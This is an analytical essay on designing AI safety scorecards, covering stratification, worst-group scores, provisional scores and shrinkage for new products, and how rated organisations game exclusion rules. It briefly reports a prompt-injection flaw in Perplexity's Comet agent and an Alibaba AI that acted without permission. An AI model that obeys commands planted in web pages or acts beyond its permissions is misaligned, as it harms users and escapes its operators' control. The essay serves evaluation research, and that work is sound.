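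*Stratification*, which means reporting results separately for groups of similar cases, suits this situation because each group can have its own margin of error. The publisher would print P's and Q's rates for ordinary and crisis conversations separately, and note that the crisis rates are too close to rank the companies. If it also wanted a single score, it could weight both companies' results by the same mix of conversations. With 70% ordinary and 30% crisis conversations, P would score 92.6% and Q 94.8%. No company gets an easier standard, because the calculation doesn't use the expected rate of failure.

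Stratification fails when the publisher divides the cases too finely. Splitting P's 100 crisis conversations by age, language and length could leave five in a group, where one bad reply changes the rate by 20 percentage points. Readers would get dozens of unreliable numbers, and a company could advertise its best one. It is better to choose a few groups in advance, based on differences that matter to users.

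A *separate score* is simpler. The publisher keeps the main score unchanged and prints a second score beside it for the hard setting, so P would show "98% ordinary, 80% crisis". This is a sensible way to introduce a new or uncertain measure without disrupting the main ranking. But journalists and buyers may quote only the first number, which would have much the same effect as excluding the setting. The second score needs equal prominence, and a company shouldn't be able to display one without the other.

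### When experts disagree about the right answer

Some publishers hold back hard settings because they can't grade them reliably, and this concern is justified. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four chatbots and often reached different verdicts. They disagreed because their clinical approaches differed in whether they put safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context first. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, also reports that the industry has no common view of how to respond appropriately to suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

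Software doesn't solve the problem. The program that *TherapyProbe* used to detect failures scored 0.71 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It found only 61% of cases of one subtler type of failure.

A published score can also rest on a disputed standard without readers noticing. Anthropic's reviewers criticised Opus 5 for suggesting less harmful substitutes for self-harm, a strategy they describe as clinically contested. A clinician who favours that strategy might have scored the model above 69%.

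A publisher can grade some replies even when experts disagree about others. Few clinicians would defend a chatbot that explains a method of suicide, even if they disagree about when it should bring up a helpline. A publisher can score the failures that experts agree on and describe the rest. It can also work with people who know the setting to decide on the expected answers before testing. Researchers who evaluated responses to domestic abuse did this with advocates who support survivors.

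If graders still disagree, the publisher can check whether their disagreement affects the ranking. Suppose three clinicians grade the same 100 replies from each of two companies, P and Q. They judge 70, 80 and 90 of P's replies acceptable, and 74, 85 and 93 of Q's. They disagree widely about how safe P is, but all three put Q ahead. The publisher could rank Q first and print the range of scores. If one clinician had put P ahead, the publisher should call the result a tie.

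This is only a partial solution. When the dispute is about values, such as how far a chatbot should respect an adult's wish to be left alone, the average of several experts' views has no special authority. In such cases, it is better for a publisher to describe what each model does and let readers judge. Artificial Analysis could have done this with the political questions it left out of its index.

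### Scoring a company by its worst group

The strictest way to include a hard setting is a *worst-group score*, which uses the lowest result from any group as the headline figure. P would get 80% and Q 85%. A company could raise its score only by improving where it is weakest, so it couldn't make up for failing people in crisis by handling more recipe requests well. No method does more to prevent the poor service that risk adjustment can excuse.

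The worst-group score is also the method most easily distorted by chance. If a company is 90% safe in each of ten groups and a publisher tests 20 conversations from each, at least one group will score 80% or lower about three times out of four through bad luck alone. Adding more groups makes every company look worse. A publisher therefore needs a minimum number of cases per group, and should compare two companies' worst-group scores only if it tested both on the same groups.

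The groups must also share a grading standard. Anthropic grades each type of multi-turn conversation with its own rubric and warns against comparing scores across types. If a publisher used the lowest of those scores as its headline score, it might just be picking the category with the strictest rubric.

A worst-group score is most useful to a buyer who can't predict who will use the model, such as a school or a public helpline. A poor result in crisis conversations matters much less to a business that uses a model to summarise invoices. For general use, the best scorecard would probably show a main score based on a fixed mix of cases and, beside it, the name and result of the worst-scoring group that was adequately tested. Readers who care about the hard setting could then see differences between companies with similar main scores.

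### Military use and major incidents in the AI Safety Index

In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute began counting hard deployment settings towards its score. It added two indicators to the seven in its Current Harms domain. One covers major safety incidents and how the company responded. The other covers military use of AI, including targeting, surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company's policies and safeguards for such work.

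A comparison with the winter 2025 edition, also from the Future of Life Institute, shows no pattern of falling grades, though one might expect that result.

| Company | Current Harms, winter 2025 | Current Harms, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Z.ai | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D- |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D- |
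| xAI | F | F |

Four companies rose, two fell and two stayed the same. These changes don't show the effect of the new indicators, because too much else changed. The companies had released new models, and the evidence covered another seven months. Two of the eight reviewers had left and one new reviewer had joined. Reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, so the two new ones might have counted for a lot or very little.

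The reviewers' comments suggest that incidents counted for more than military use. The Institute says that documented harms lowered the scores of companies with otherwise strong benchmark results. It mentions the lawsuits over deaths involving OpenAI's and Google's products, yet OpenAI's grade rose and Google's didn't change. Meta's grade fell, which fits the incidents on its record, but its benchmark results were also missing from this edition. Alibaba's grade rose despite an incident in which its AI acted without permission, and reviewers credited the company with handling it properly.

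Reviewers explicitly weighed military use for only one of the nine companies, Anthropic. They criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but noted its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its grade still rose. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence contracts, so the indicator isn't yet very useful for comparing companies.

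The military indicator also has a case-mix problem, because it covers both how much military work a company does and how carefully it controls that work. A company with no military customers and a company with many customers and strict rules could earn the same mark for opposite reasons. The evidence is also uneven, since journalists have reported on Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon in some detail, but for the Chinese companies reviewers had mainly US allegations of military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny. Separate marks for the extent of the work and for the controls would be easier to interpret.

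The Institute could measure the effect of an addition like this with little extra work. In the edition that introduces a new indicator, each reviewer could grade the domain twice, with and without the indicator. The companies, models, evidence and reviewers would be the same for both grades, so any difference would come from the hard setting.

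## Should a new product be scored before it has a record?

The Future of Life Institute began grading companies on major safety incidents, a kind of evidence that new products lack. A chatbot launched last week has no incident record, few complaints and often no independent test results. A publisher can leave it out until the evidence builds up, or score it on what is available at launch. It is usually better to test the product at launch and print a *provisional score*, an early score marked as resting on less evidence than usual. AI developers replace their products so quickly that a publisher who waits may not have a reliable score until most users have moved on. Waiting suits things that last for years, such as investment funds.

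### Why raters wait

A rater has few observations of a new product. If 28 of 30 test conversations are safe, the score is 93%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 98%, so the product could belong near the top of a table or well down it. A publisher can narrow that interval by running several hundred more test conversations in the week of the launch, but it has to wait for complaints and incidents to accumulate.

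An incident record also depends on how much people have used the product. Suppose two products each cause serious harm once in a million conversations. The older one has had 50 million conversations and about 50 incidents. The new one has had 200,000 conversations, so there is an 82% chance that it has had no incidents. A publisher that only counted incidents would conclude that the new product was much safer. Harm can also take months to become public, especially if it comes out through a lawsuit. A new product's empty incident record is therefore missing data rather than a good result.

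Raters also worry about grading a new product on early faults that the developer will soon fix. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 AI agents, reports that security researchers found several faults in Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, in 2025. Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command, and attackers could use specially written web addresses to extract data from connected services. A grade based on faults like these may be out of date within weeks. But people use the faulty version in the meantime, and anyone deciding whether to install it needs to know about the faults.

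### How old the evidence is in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute chose companies for its summer 2026 scorecard partly from a leaderboard dated 11 April, and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported the results on 7 July, 34 days later. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. By 21 July, *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), had also listed xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as new releases. Within two weeks of the scorecard's publication, three of the nine companies had newer models than those their grades were based on.

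A month is not long for seven experts to review nine companies, and most of the delay comes from the gap between editions. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the winter edition on 8 November 2025, so a model released the next day could not have affected a published grade until 7 July 2026, eight months later.

The winter report, published in December, names four models that its evidence doesn't reflect: Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their developers held the top four places in the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 was never rated as Anthropic's flagship. It was too new for the winter edition, and by the summer edition Anthropic had replaced both it and its successor, Opus 4.6. A later cut-off date would have let the Institute consider Opus 4.5's improvement over Opus 4.1 in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

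The selection date also affects which companies are graded. When the Institute chose companies in April, DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment in research. DeepSeek then released its V4 model, which might have earned it a place without an exception if the selection had been later. A company that released its first strong model in May would have received no grade.

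Readers can easily assume the evidence is more recent than it is. The reviewers received it on 3 June, but the introduction to the summer report describes a June order by the US government that suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release. NDTV reports that the government had imposed restrictions by 12 June and lifted them on 30 June.

A model launch makes only part of the index out of date. Whistleblower protection and company structure, for example, stay the same. A launch most affects two domains: Risk Assessment, which covers work on current flagship models, and Current Harms, which includes the model benchmarks. Together they make up a third of the overall score. A scorecard that rates only models can lose all its relevance after a launch, although its publisher can rerun the tests quickly.

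On 2 December 2026, the summer edition was still the latest listed among the Future of Life Institute's recent projects, and its evidence was six months old. Google's grade was based mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Gray Swan's tracker already had results for Gemini 4 Argon.

### When waiting produces no evidence

Waiting to score a new product helps only if evidence accumulates in the meantime. The AI Agent Index (Staufer et al., February 2026) gives some reason to doubt that it will. It records what developers had disclosed about 30 agents by 31 December 2025. Developers had released 24 of these agents, or given them major agentic features, in 2024 or 2025.

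For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Developers published capability results more often, with benchmark results for nine agents. Only four agents had their own system card, not just one for the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four agents.

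These figures measure disclosure, not safety. A developer may have tested an agent thoroughly and published nothing, and Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents themselves. The index also doesn't compare older agents with newer ones, so it can't show whether disclosure improves with age. But a recent product can have good documentation. Claude Code, which Anthropic first released in 2025, was the only agent with information in all eight of the index's safety categories. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one category.

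If a developer publishes nothing, a scorecard publisher that waits a year will still have little evidence except incident reports. The publisher would do better to run its own tests.

The AI Agent Index sets no minimum age for the agents it includes. An agent must be available to the public, able to do general tasks and usable without software engineering skills. It must also meet at least one test of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. A scorecard could use a similar rule and score a product once it reaches a certain number of users. This would cover a product that attracted millions of people in its first month, which a waiting period would exclude. But it could miss a small companion app with very vulnerable users, so the publisher would need a lower threshold for such apps.

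### What waiting does to a company's score

Suppose a company's established products handle 95% of conversations safely, and a new product handles 70% safely. The publisher excludes the new product until it is a year old. If that product carries 40% of use, the published score is 95%, but the use-weighted score is:

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%

The published score is 10 points too high. The error grows as users move to the new product.

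| New product's share of use | Published score | Use-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 92.5% |
| 40% | 95% | 85% |
| 80% | 95% | 75% |

A company can therefore become much less safe for its users while its published score stays the same. Waiting to score a new product can also hurt a company that has improved. If the new product were 99% safe and carried 40% of use, the use-weighted score would be 96.6%, but the published score would not reflect the improvement.

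A waiting period also has to be short compared with the time a product stays current. If products are replaced after nine months and the publisher waits six, each product has a score for only its last three months. If the publisher waits a year, every product is replaced before it gets a score.

### Investment funds and the three-year rule

Morningstar, an investment research firm, doesn't rate funds with less than three years of history. It ranks each fund against others in its category, giving five stars to the top 10% and one star to the bottom 10%. At three years, the rating depends entirely on the three-year record. Morningstar adds longer records as they become available, and once a fund is ten years old, its ten-year record counts for half the rating.

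Requiring a three-year record before scoring makes sense for investment funds. A manager can beat the market for a year by luck, and an investor who wants a longer record can choose an older fund. A three-year-old fund may also still follow much the same strategy it started with. But few people would choose a three-year-old AI model, and a developer may have replaced the model inside an older product several times. If the three years restarted with each major update, the rule would have excluded at least 24 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index.

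A long record can still mislead if the company decides when to reveal it. Some fund managers start several funds privately, a practice known as incubation, and open only the successful ones to the public. Evans (2010) found in *Mutual Fund Incubation* that these funds outperformed others while they were private, but not after the public could invest.

Chance alone can produce an impressive private record. Suppose a firm starts ten funds, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year. Any given fund has a one in eight chance of winning three years in a row, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 74%. The firm can advertise that fund and close the others. A minimum age doesn't prevent this if the private years count. An AI developer can do much the same by testing several variants and publishing only the best. A publisher should therefore test the version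 that the public receives.

### "Too new" labels in Medicare

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) gives star ratings to Medicare Advantage plans, which US health insurers offer as a private alternative to the standard Medicare programme. CMS's *Medicare 2026 Part C & D Star Ratings Technical Notes* (2025) includes the label "Plan too new to be measured". CMS uses different labels for plans that are too small, plans that lack enough data, and plans whose data is biased, wrong, or missing despite being required.

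How long a Medicare plan counts as too new to rate depends on the measure. CMS's *2026 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2025) lists plans that started after 1 January 2024 as too new for a complaints rating. The ratings were released on 9 October 2025, so a plan could be 21 months old and still have no result. For call centres, the cut-off was 1 January 2025. A safety scorecard could also set a separate wait for each kind of evidence. Complaints might need to be collected for several months, but there is no reason to delay a test that takes a day.

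CMS uses the label "too new" differently for complaints and patient surveys. For complaints, it labels a new plan without checking whether a result exists, which can discard useful data. For patient surveys, it uses the label only if it can't find a valid result. A scorecard publisher should normally follow the survey rule, because a product's age is a poor reason to throw away a sound test result.

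CMS also has a rule based directly on the quality of the evidence. On many clinical measures, it publishes results for plans with 500 to 999 members only if the results have a reliability of at least 0.7. *Reliability* usually means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than chance. Under a rule like this, a new AI product with 500 test results could qualify for a score even if a three-year-old product with only ten results did not.

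New evidence can count for less at first. CMS's *2026 star ratings measures* gives two revised health measures a weight of 1 in their first year back and 3 after that. Those weights apply to new measures rather than new plans, but a publisher could weight new products in a similar way. If the new product in the earlier example counted for a third of its share of use, the company would score 90.5%. That is closer to the use-weighted score of 85%, but still credits the company with a safety level that many of its users don't get.

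CMS can require Medicare plans to report data, so a plan that is too new to rate this year will probably have results later. An AI scorecard's publisher usually has to rely on voluntary disclosure or its own tests, which is an important weakness in the comparison with Medicare. If the publisher prints "too new" and does nothing else, the product may become obsolete before it gets a score.

### Carrying over the underlying model's score

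Instead of leaving a new product's score blank, a publisher can give the product the score of its underlying model. This is attractive because almost all the agents in the AI Agent Index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues note that this concentration could let evaluators focus on a handful of models.

But they also argue that an agent's safety depends on its planning, tools, memory and policies. HubSpot's Breeze agents and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent both run on OpenAI models. ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual browser and asks for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as paying. Breeze agents work mainly with a company's internal data, and events can trigger them to run in the background without approval. A score for the underlying model can't capture these differences.

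Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among models from different developers, so they have no single score to carry over. A carried-over score can also be too low. Claude Opus 5's API score on suicide and self-harm, for example, would underrate claude.ai, which adds its own safety instructions.

Medicare has a similar problem because it rates contracts, and one contract can cover several plans. A new plan under an old contract therefore gets the contract's star rating, which is reasonable if the insurer runs all its plans in much the same way. An AI publisher could likewise carry a score over after a small update to the same product, preferably after checking a sample of cases on both versions. For a new agent or companion app, the publisher should list the model's score under the model's name and leave the product's score blank until someone tests the product.

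### Provisional scores

A provisional score can be useful even if it is imprecise. The company in the earlier example scores 95% on its established products, and its new product carries 40% of use. With no results for the new product, the company's overall score could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. If the publisher tests 30 conversations with the new product and 21 are safe, the product scores 70%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 83%. If the score for the established products is exact, the company's overall score is then 85%, with a range of about 78% to 90%.

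Thirty conversations can't show exactly how safe the new product is, but they are good evidence that the published 95% is too high. Given the range, a buyer who requires 95% can reject the company now, but a buyer who requires 85% needs more tests.

The main objection is that a provisional score can damage a good product. About one in 16 products that are really 95% safe would score 87% or less in 30 conversations by bad luck, and newspapers might quote that first score for months. This is a good reason to test more than 30 conversations, print the range beside the score and avoid ranking products whose scores are too close to separate. The result should still be published, because a delay would benefit bad products as well.

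A provisional score should also have an end date or a minimum number of cases, so that it doesn't stay provisional indefinitely. Evidence from tests can become final while the incident record is still blank.

### Shrinkage and the choice of comparison group

*Shrinkage* deals with a small sample by pulling its result towards the average of a comparison group. The publisher decides how many cases the group's average should count for and adds them to the real results:

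adjusted score = (safe results + group weight × group average) ÷ (number of results + group weight)

Suppose a new product has 28 safe results in 30, or 93.3%, and the publisher adjusts its score by adding a comparison group weighted as 50 cases. If that group is past launches, which averaged 80% safe, the adjusted score is (28 + 40)/80, or 85%. Using established products, which averaged 95%, raises it to (28 + 47.5)/80, or 94.4%.

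The product's results are the same in both calculations, but its two scores differ by more than 9 points. Comparing it with established products raises its score above its own test result. The choice of comparison group matters less as evidence accumulates. With 280 safe results in 300, the adjusted scores would be 91.4% and 93.6%.

The weight should be smaller when products in the group differ more from one another, because past launches are then a poorer guide to the next one. In a common version of the method, the weight is *m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1, where *m* is the group's average and *s* is the standard deviation of the products' true scores. For past launches averaging 80%, a weight of 50 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the weight would fall to about 6 and the new product's adjusted score would rise to 91%.

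A publisher can use the same weight to set a minimum number of results. In this version of shrinkage, reliability is the number of results divided by the sum of that number and the weight. With a weight of 50, a score based on 30 results has a reliability of 0.375, and the publisher would need 117 results to reach the 0.7 that CMS requires of small plans.

Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, disputed the comparison group Medicare used to estimate hospitals' death rates after heart attacks. Hospitals with few patients provided little evidence, so Medicare's method pulled their results towards the average for all hospitals. But hospitals that treat few heart attacks tend to have higher death rates, so the method made them look closer to average than they were. Silber and colleagues proposed including the number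 of patients in the model, so that a small hospital's estimate would move towards the results of similar-sized hospitals instead.

AI launches raise the same issue if new products tend to be less safe than established ones. A new product has few results because it is new, and being new may also make it less safe. Pulling its score towards the average for established products ignores that risk, which is the one that worries users. Past launches are a better comparison, ideally of the same kind of product, since a coding tool's safety record is little help in predicting how safe a companion app will be.

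The counterargument is that it is unfair to score one provider partly on the results of others. An excellent small hospital could look worse because other small hospitals have poor results, and a careful AI developer could lose points because its rivals launched unsafe products. This objection is strongest when the score leads to a penalty or a prize. For someone choosing a hospital or a chatbot, though, the more accurate prediction is usually more useful, even if it is partly based on what others have done.

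Shrinkage can also make a dangerous product look safer. If only 15 of 30 conversations were safe, pulling the result towards past launches would raise the score from 50% to 69%. A product as safe as the average past launch would do that badly in only about one in 4,000 such tests, so the low result should be investigated rather than adjusted upward. The publisher should always print the unadjusted result and the number of cases beside the adjusted score.

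### The options compared

The table applies each option to the company whose new product had 21 safe results in 30. The 93% score for the model inside that product is an assumption.

| Option | New product's score | Company's score |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | None | 95% |
| "Too new" label | "Too new" | 95%, with the label |
| Underlying model's score | 93% | 94.2% |
| Shrinkage towards established products | 86% | 91.3% |
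| New product at a third of its weight | 70% | 90.5% |
| Shrinkage towards past launches | 76% | 87.5% |
| Provisional score | 70% (52% to 83%) | 85% (78% to 90%) |

The provisional score is the best default because it uses the new product's own results and shows how uncertain they are. Shrinkage towards past launches is a useful addition when a publisher has to rank products with very different numbers of results. If the publisher can't test a product at all, labelling it "too new" is more honest than giving it a borrowed score. But when products with that label account for 40% of use, the publisher should present the 95% as a score for established products only and leave the company's overall score blank.

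## How do rated organisations respond to exclusion rules?

Rated organisations may respond to a scorecard's rules by avoiding hard cases that count towards their scores or by moving cases into exempt categories. Researchers have studied both responses in hospitals and schools. There is much less evidence about AI developers, and most of it concerns which versions they submit for testing and whom they allow to test them.

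### Surgeons who turned away sicker patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery. It added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both from November of that year. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) explains why surgeons might still turn away very sick patients. A surgeon can see signs of risk that the state's data doesn't record. The gap between weaker and better surgeons may also be widest for the sickest patients, so weaker surgeons can hide it by treating healthier people. And even if the adjustment is fair on average, a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation.

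Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, a method called difference-in-differences. They studied elderly patients who had bypass surgery and, separately, all elderly patients who had heart attacks, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on can change who is in the first group but not the second. The researchers measured how ill patients already were by their hospital spending and days in hospital over the previous year.

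By these measures, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. The share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%. The whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital that year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%. Their death rate rose by about 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not clearly change in another.

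The report cards had some benefits. Teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a stand-in for good hospitals, began treating a larger share of the sickest heart attack patients. But the researchers concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. They didn't study the long run, when hospitals might have improved their care.

Earlier studies found that bypass surgery in New York became much safer after the state published death rates. Dranove and colleagues object that those studies looked only at patients who had the operation. Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients. Ninety are ordinary patients, and 2% of them would die after surgery. The other ten are very sick, and two of them would die with surgery and four without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, the expected death rate is 3.8%. Refusing the ten sickest lowers the rate to 2% but causes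 two more deaths.

Surgeons' accounts support the finding. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Other surveys found report cards had little effect on decisions.

Publishing results can still benefit patients. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) reports that reviews find mostly positive effects on patients, although findings vary widely between studies. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) also finds modest improvements in some outcomes, along with avoidance of high-risk cases. A publisher could try to keep those improvements while excluding from the published results the cases that surgeons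 are most tempted to avoid.

### New York stops counting patients in shock

New York tried this with *percutaneous coronary intervention* (PCI), in which a doctor opens a blocked artery through a thin tube. The state had published death rates after PCI since the early 1990s. The most dangerous cases were heart attack patients in *cardiogenic shock*, whose hearts could no longer pump enough blood. Zimmet's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* gives a death rate of about 0.6% for planned PCI and more than 40% for patients in shock. One patient in shock therefore adds as much to a doctor's expected deaths as about 67 planned procedures.

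Doctors in states with public reporting seem to have avoided such patients. The American College of Cardiology's *Public Reporting and Outcomes in Acute MI* (2015) summarises a study of 84,121 heart attack patients. In reporting states, the odds of having PCI were 19% lower than elsewhere, and 42% lower for patients in shock or cardiac arrest. The odds of dying in hospital were 21% higher. But states differ in many other ways that could have caused these results.

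In 2006, New York stopped counting patients in shock in its published death rates for PCI, first as a trial and then permanently from 2008. This let researchers compare the state before and after the change. James McCabe and colleagues studied 45,977 heart attack patients in shock from 2002 to 2012, of whom 11,298 were in New York. The others were in California, Michigan and New Jersey, which didn't publish death rates for PCI, and in Massachusetts, which did. Massachusetts kept patients in shock in its figures, according to Cardiovascular Business.

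Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) reports results adjusted for differences between patients. Patients in New York were 28% more likely to have PCI after the change than before it, compared with 9% in the other states. The New York patients' risk of dying in hospital fell by 24%, compared with 9% elsewhere.

Before the change, 47.1% of New York's patients in shock died in hospital. A 9% fall in their risk, as happened elsewhere, would have reduced that to about 43%. New York's 24% fall reduces it to about 36%, which saves roughly seven more lives for every 100 patients. This is the strongest evidence for leaving hard cases out of a published score, and a publisher who wants to count everything has to take it seriously.

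But the extra procedures can't account for all of those lives. The share of New York patients who had PCI started at 30.5%, and the same calculation puts it at about 39% with the change and 33% without it. That is six extra procedures for every 100 patients. Even if each one had saved a life, that would still be fewer than seven lives. Doctors may have improved care in other ways once these deaths no longer counted against them, or the patients recorded as being in shock may have been less ill than before.

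### Why the studies disagree

Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, studied the same change and reached a less favourable result. They drew on a national sample of hospital records and matched patients in New York with similar patients in Michigan. These are the shares who had PCI:

| | 2002–2005 | 2006–2007 | 2008–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
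| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |

New York's rate rose substantially, but Michigan's rose more, although its rules hadn't changed, and the gap between the two states widened from 10 points to 17. Michigan's rate also rose more in percentage terms (40% against 31%), so the choice between points and percentages doesn't explain why the studies conflict. Comparisons with New Jersey and California gave largely similar results, so the choice of Michigan doesn't explain the conflict either.

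McCabe's study deserves more weight because it used statewide records and many more patients. Bangalore and colleagues matched only 1,063 patients from each state, and their margins of error are wide enough that Michigan's larger rise could be due to chance. Still, they found no sign that New York was catching up, as it should have if the exclusion had worked. In both studies, New York's doctors performed PCI on patients in shock less often than doctors elsewhere throughout the period. Both teams suggest that doctors remained reluctant to take high-risk cases. Most of their other patients still counted towards their ratings, and cautious doctors may not start treating the sickest patients again as soon as the rule changes.

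A later exclusion seems to have had no effect. In 2010, New York also stopped counting some patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest. *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017) compared 5,619 cardiac arrest patients in New York with about 20,000 in other states. New York's patients were 21% less likely to have PCI before the exclusion and 18% less likely after it, a change small enough to be chance. Deaths didn't fall faster in New York either. The exclusion covered only some of the patients in the study, so any effect would be harder to detect.

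Together, the studies suggest that leaving patients in shock out of the published figures probably led to more treatment for some of them, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The figures also no longer showed which hospitals did well with patients in shock, even though these patients had the most to gain from a good hospital.

### Moving cases into an exempt category

Once New York exempted patients in shock, doctors had a reason to show that a patient qualified. They could do this with *right heart catheterisation*, a test that measures pressure inside the heart. Zimmet reports that Bangalore and colleagues found that, after the exclusion began, the test became less common among heart attack patients in general but more common among those in shock.

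Doctors may have been documenting real cases more carefully, but they may also have recorded some borderline patients as being in shock, which would lower the death rate for shock without improving anyone's care. Suppose 47 of 100 patients in shock die. If doctors also record 20 milder cases as shock, and four of those patients die, the rate falls from 47% to 42.5%. McCabe and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but hospital records capture only part of how ill someone is. Relabelling could therefore explain some of the fall in the death rate that the extra procedures can't.

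Schools have a similar incentive when pupils with disabilities don't count towards their rating. *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (2002), by David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler, found that after Florida introduced high-stakes tests, schools became more likely to classify pupils as disabled if the pupils came from low-income families or had previously done badly. The practice was concentrated in poorer schools that were close to failing. *Tinkering Toward Accolades* (2006), by Julie Berry Cullen and Randall Reback, found that Texas schools manipulated who took the tests to a moderate extent in the 1990s.

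Later work complicates the Florida finding. Rajashri Chakrabarti examined Florida schools that, if they failed again, risked losing pupils to private schools through vouchers. She found no evidence that these schools moved pupils into exempt special education categories, but she found that they moved more pupils into an exempt category for those with limited English. Schools may have preferred the limited-English exemption because Florida also offered vouchers to disabled pupils, so classifying a child as disabled could cost a school money.

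An AI developer can relabel a product more easily than a doctor can change a diagnosis, because it only has to add "beta", "experimental" or "research preview" to the name. Such labels have already affected safety reporting. Gemini 2.5 Pro was available to the public in April 2025 when Google told TechCrunch that it hadn't published a model card (a summary of a model's testing and limits) because it considered the release experimental. Google said that it had tested the model for safety, and it published a card later that month. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same month without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

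Neither case shows that a company chose a label to avoid scrutiny, and it is still unclear whether any developer has used one to stay out of a scorecard. But a scorecard that exempted "beta" products would give developers a reason to keep products in beta. A rule based on the number of users is harder to get around because a new label doesn't change how many people use the product.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

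A developer can also influence its score by choosing which version to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer from two unnamed models. Its operators let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the result they liked best. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

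The operators disputed parts of the analysis. They said private testing helps developers find out what people prefer, and that every developer was welcome to submit models. In their view, a developer that chooses to test more versions isn't treating its rivals unfairly. That defence is reasonable if the published score belongs to the version the public gets, but Meta's high-ranking entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, that differed from the model it released for download. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules.

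Chatbot Arena measures what people like, but the same selection could inflate a safety score even if every version were equally safe. Suppose a developer tests ten versions on 400 prompts each, and each version would handle 90% of such prompts safely in the long run. If chance affects each version's result independently, the best of the ten will score about 92.3% on average. If the developer tested that version again on new prompts, its expected score would be 90%. The extra 2.3 percentage points come from choosing the version after seeing the results, as with privately incubated investment funds.

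A leaderboard can overstate its top score even if no developer does this. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out that the model in first place is usually there partly through luck, so its score tends to be too high. To estimate the size of the error, they repeatedly draw smaller sets of tasks from a benchmark, rank the models on each set, and measure how far the winner's score exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale the result to the full number of tasks.

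Xu and colleagues estimate that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and by more than one point on seven of them. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders were tied at 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. To check the method, the researchers used half of each benchmark's tasks to choose a winner and the other half to test it. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

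The 14 benchmarks cover skills such as programming, customer service and following instructions, so the figures don't apply directly to safety scorecards. But the reasoning applies to any ranking of closely matched models on a limited number of cases, and it gives publishers a reason to be careful about removing cases. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so cutting a test from 400 tasks to 100 would roughly double it. The largest correction was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

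Larger tests don't stop developers from privately choosing which versions' results to report. Xu and colleagues warn that this selective reporting can add a bias that their correction isn't designed to remove. A publisher can't estimate that bias without knowing how many versions each developer tried.

### When a developer withholds a model

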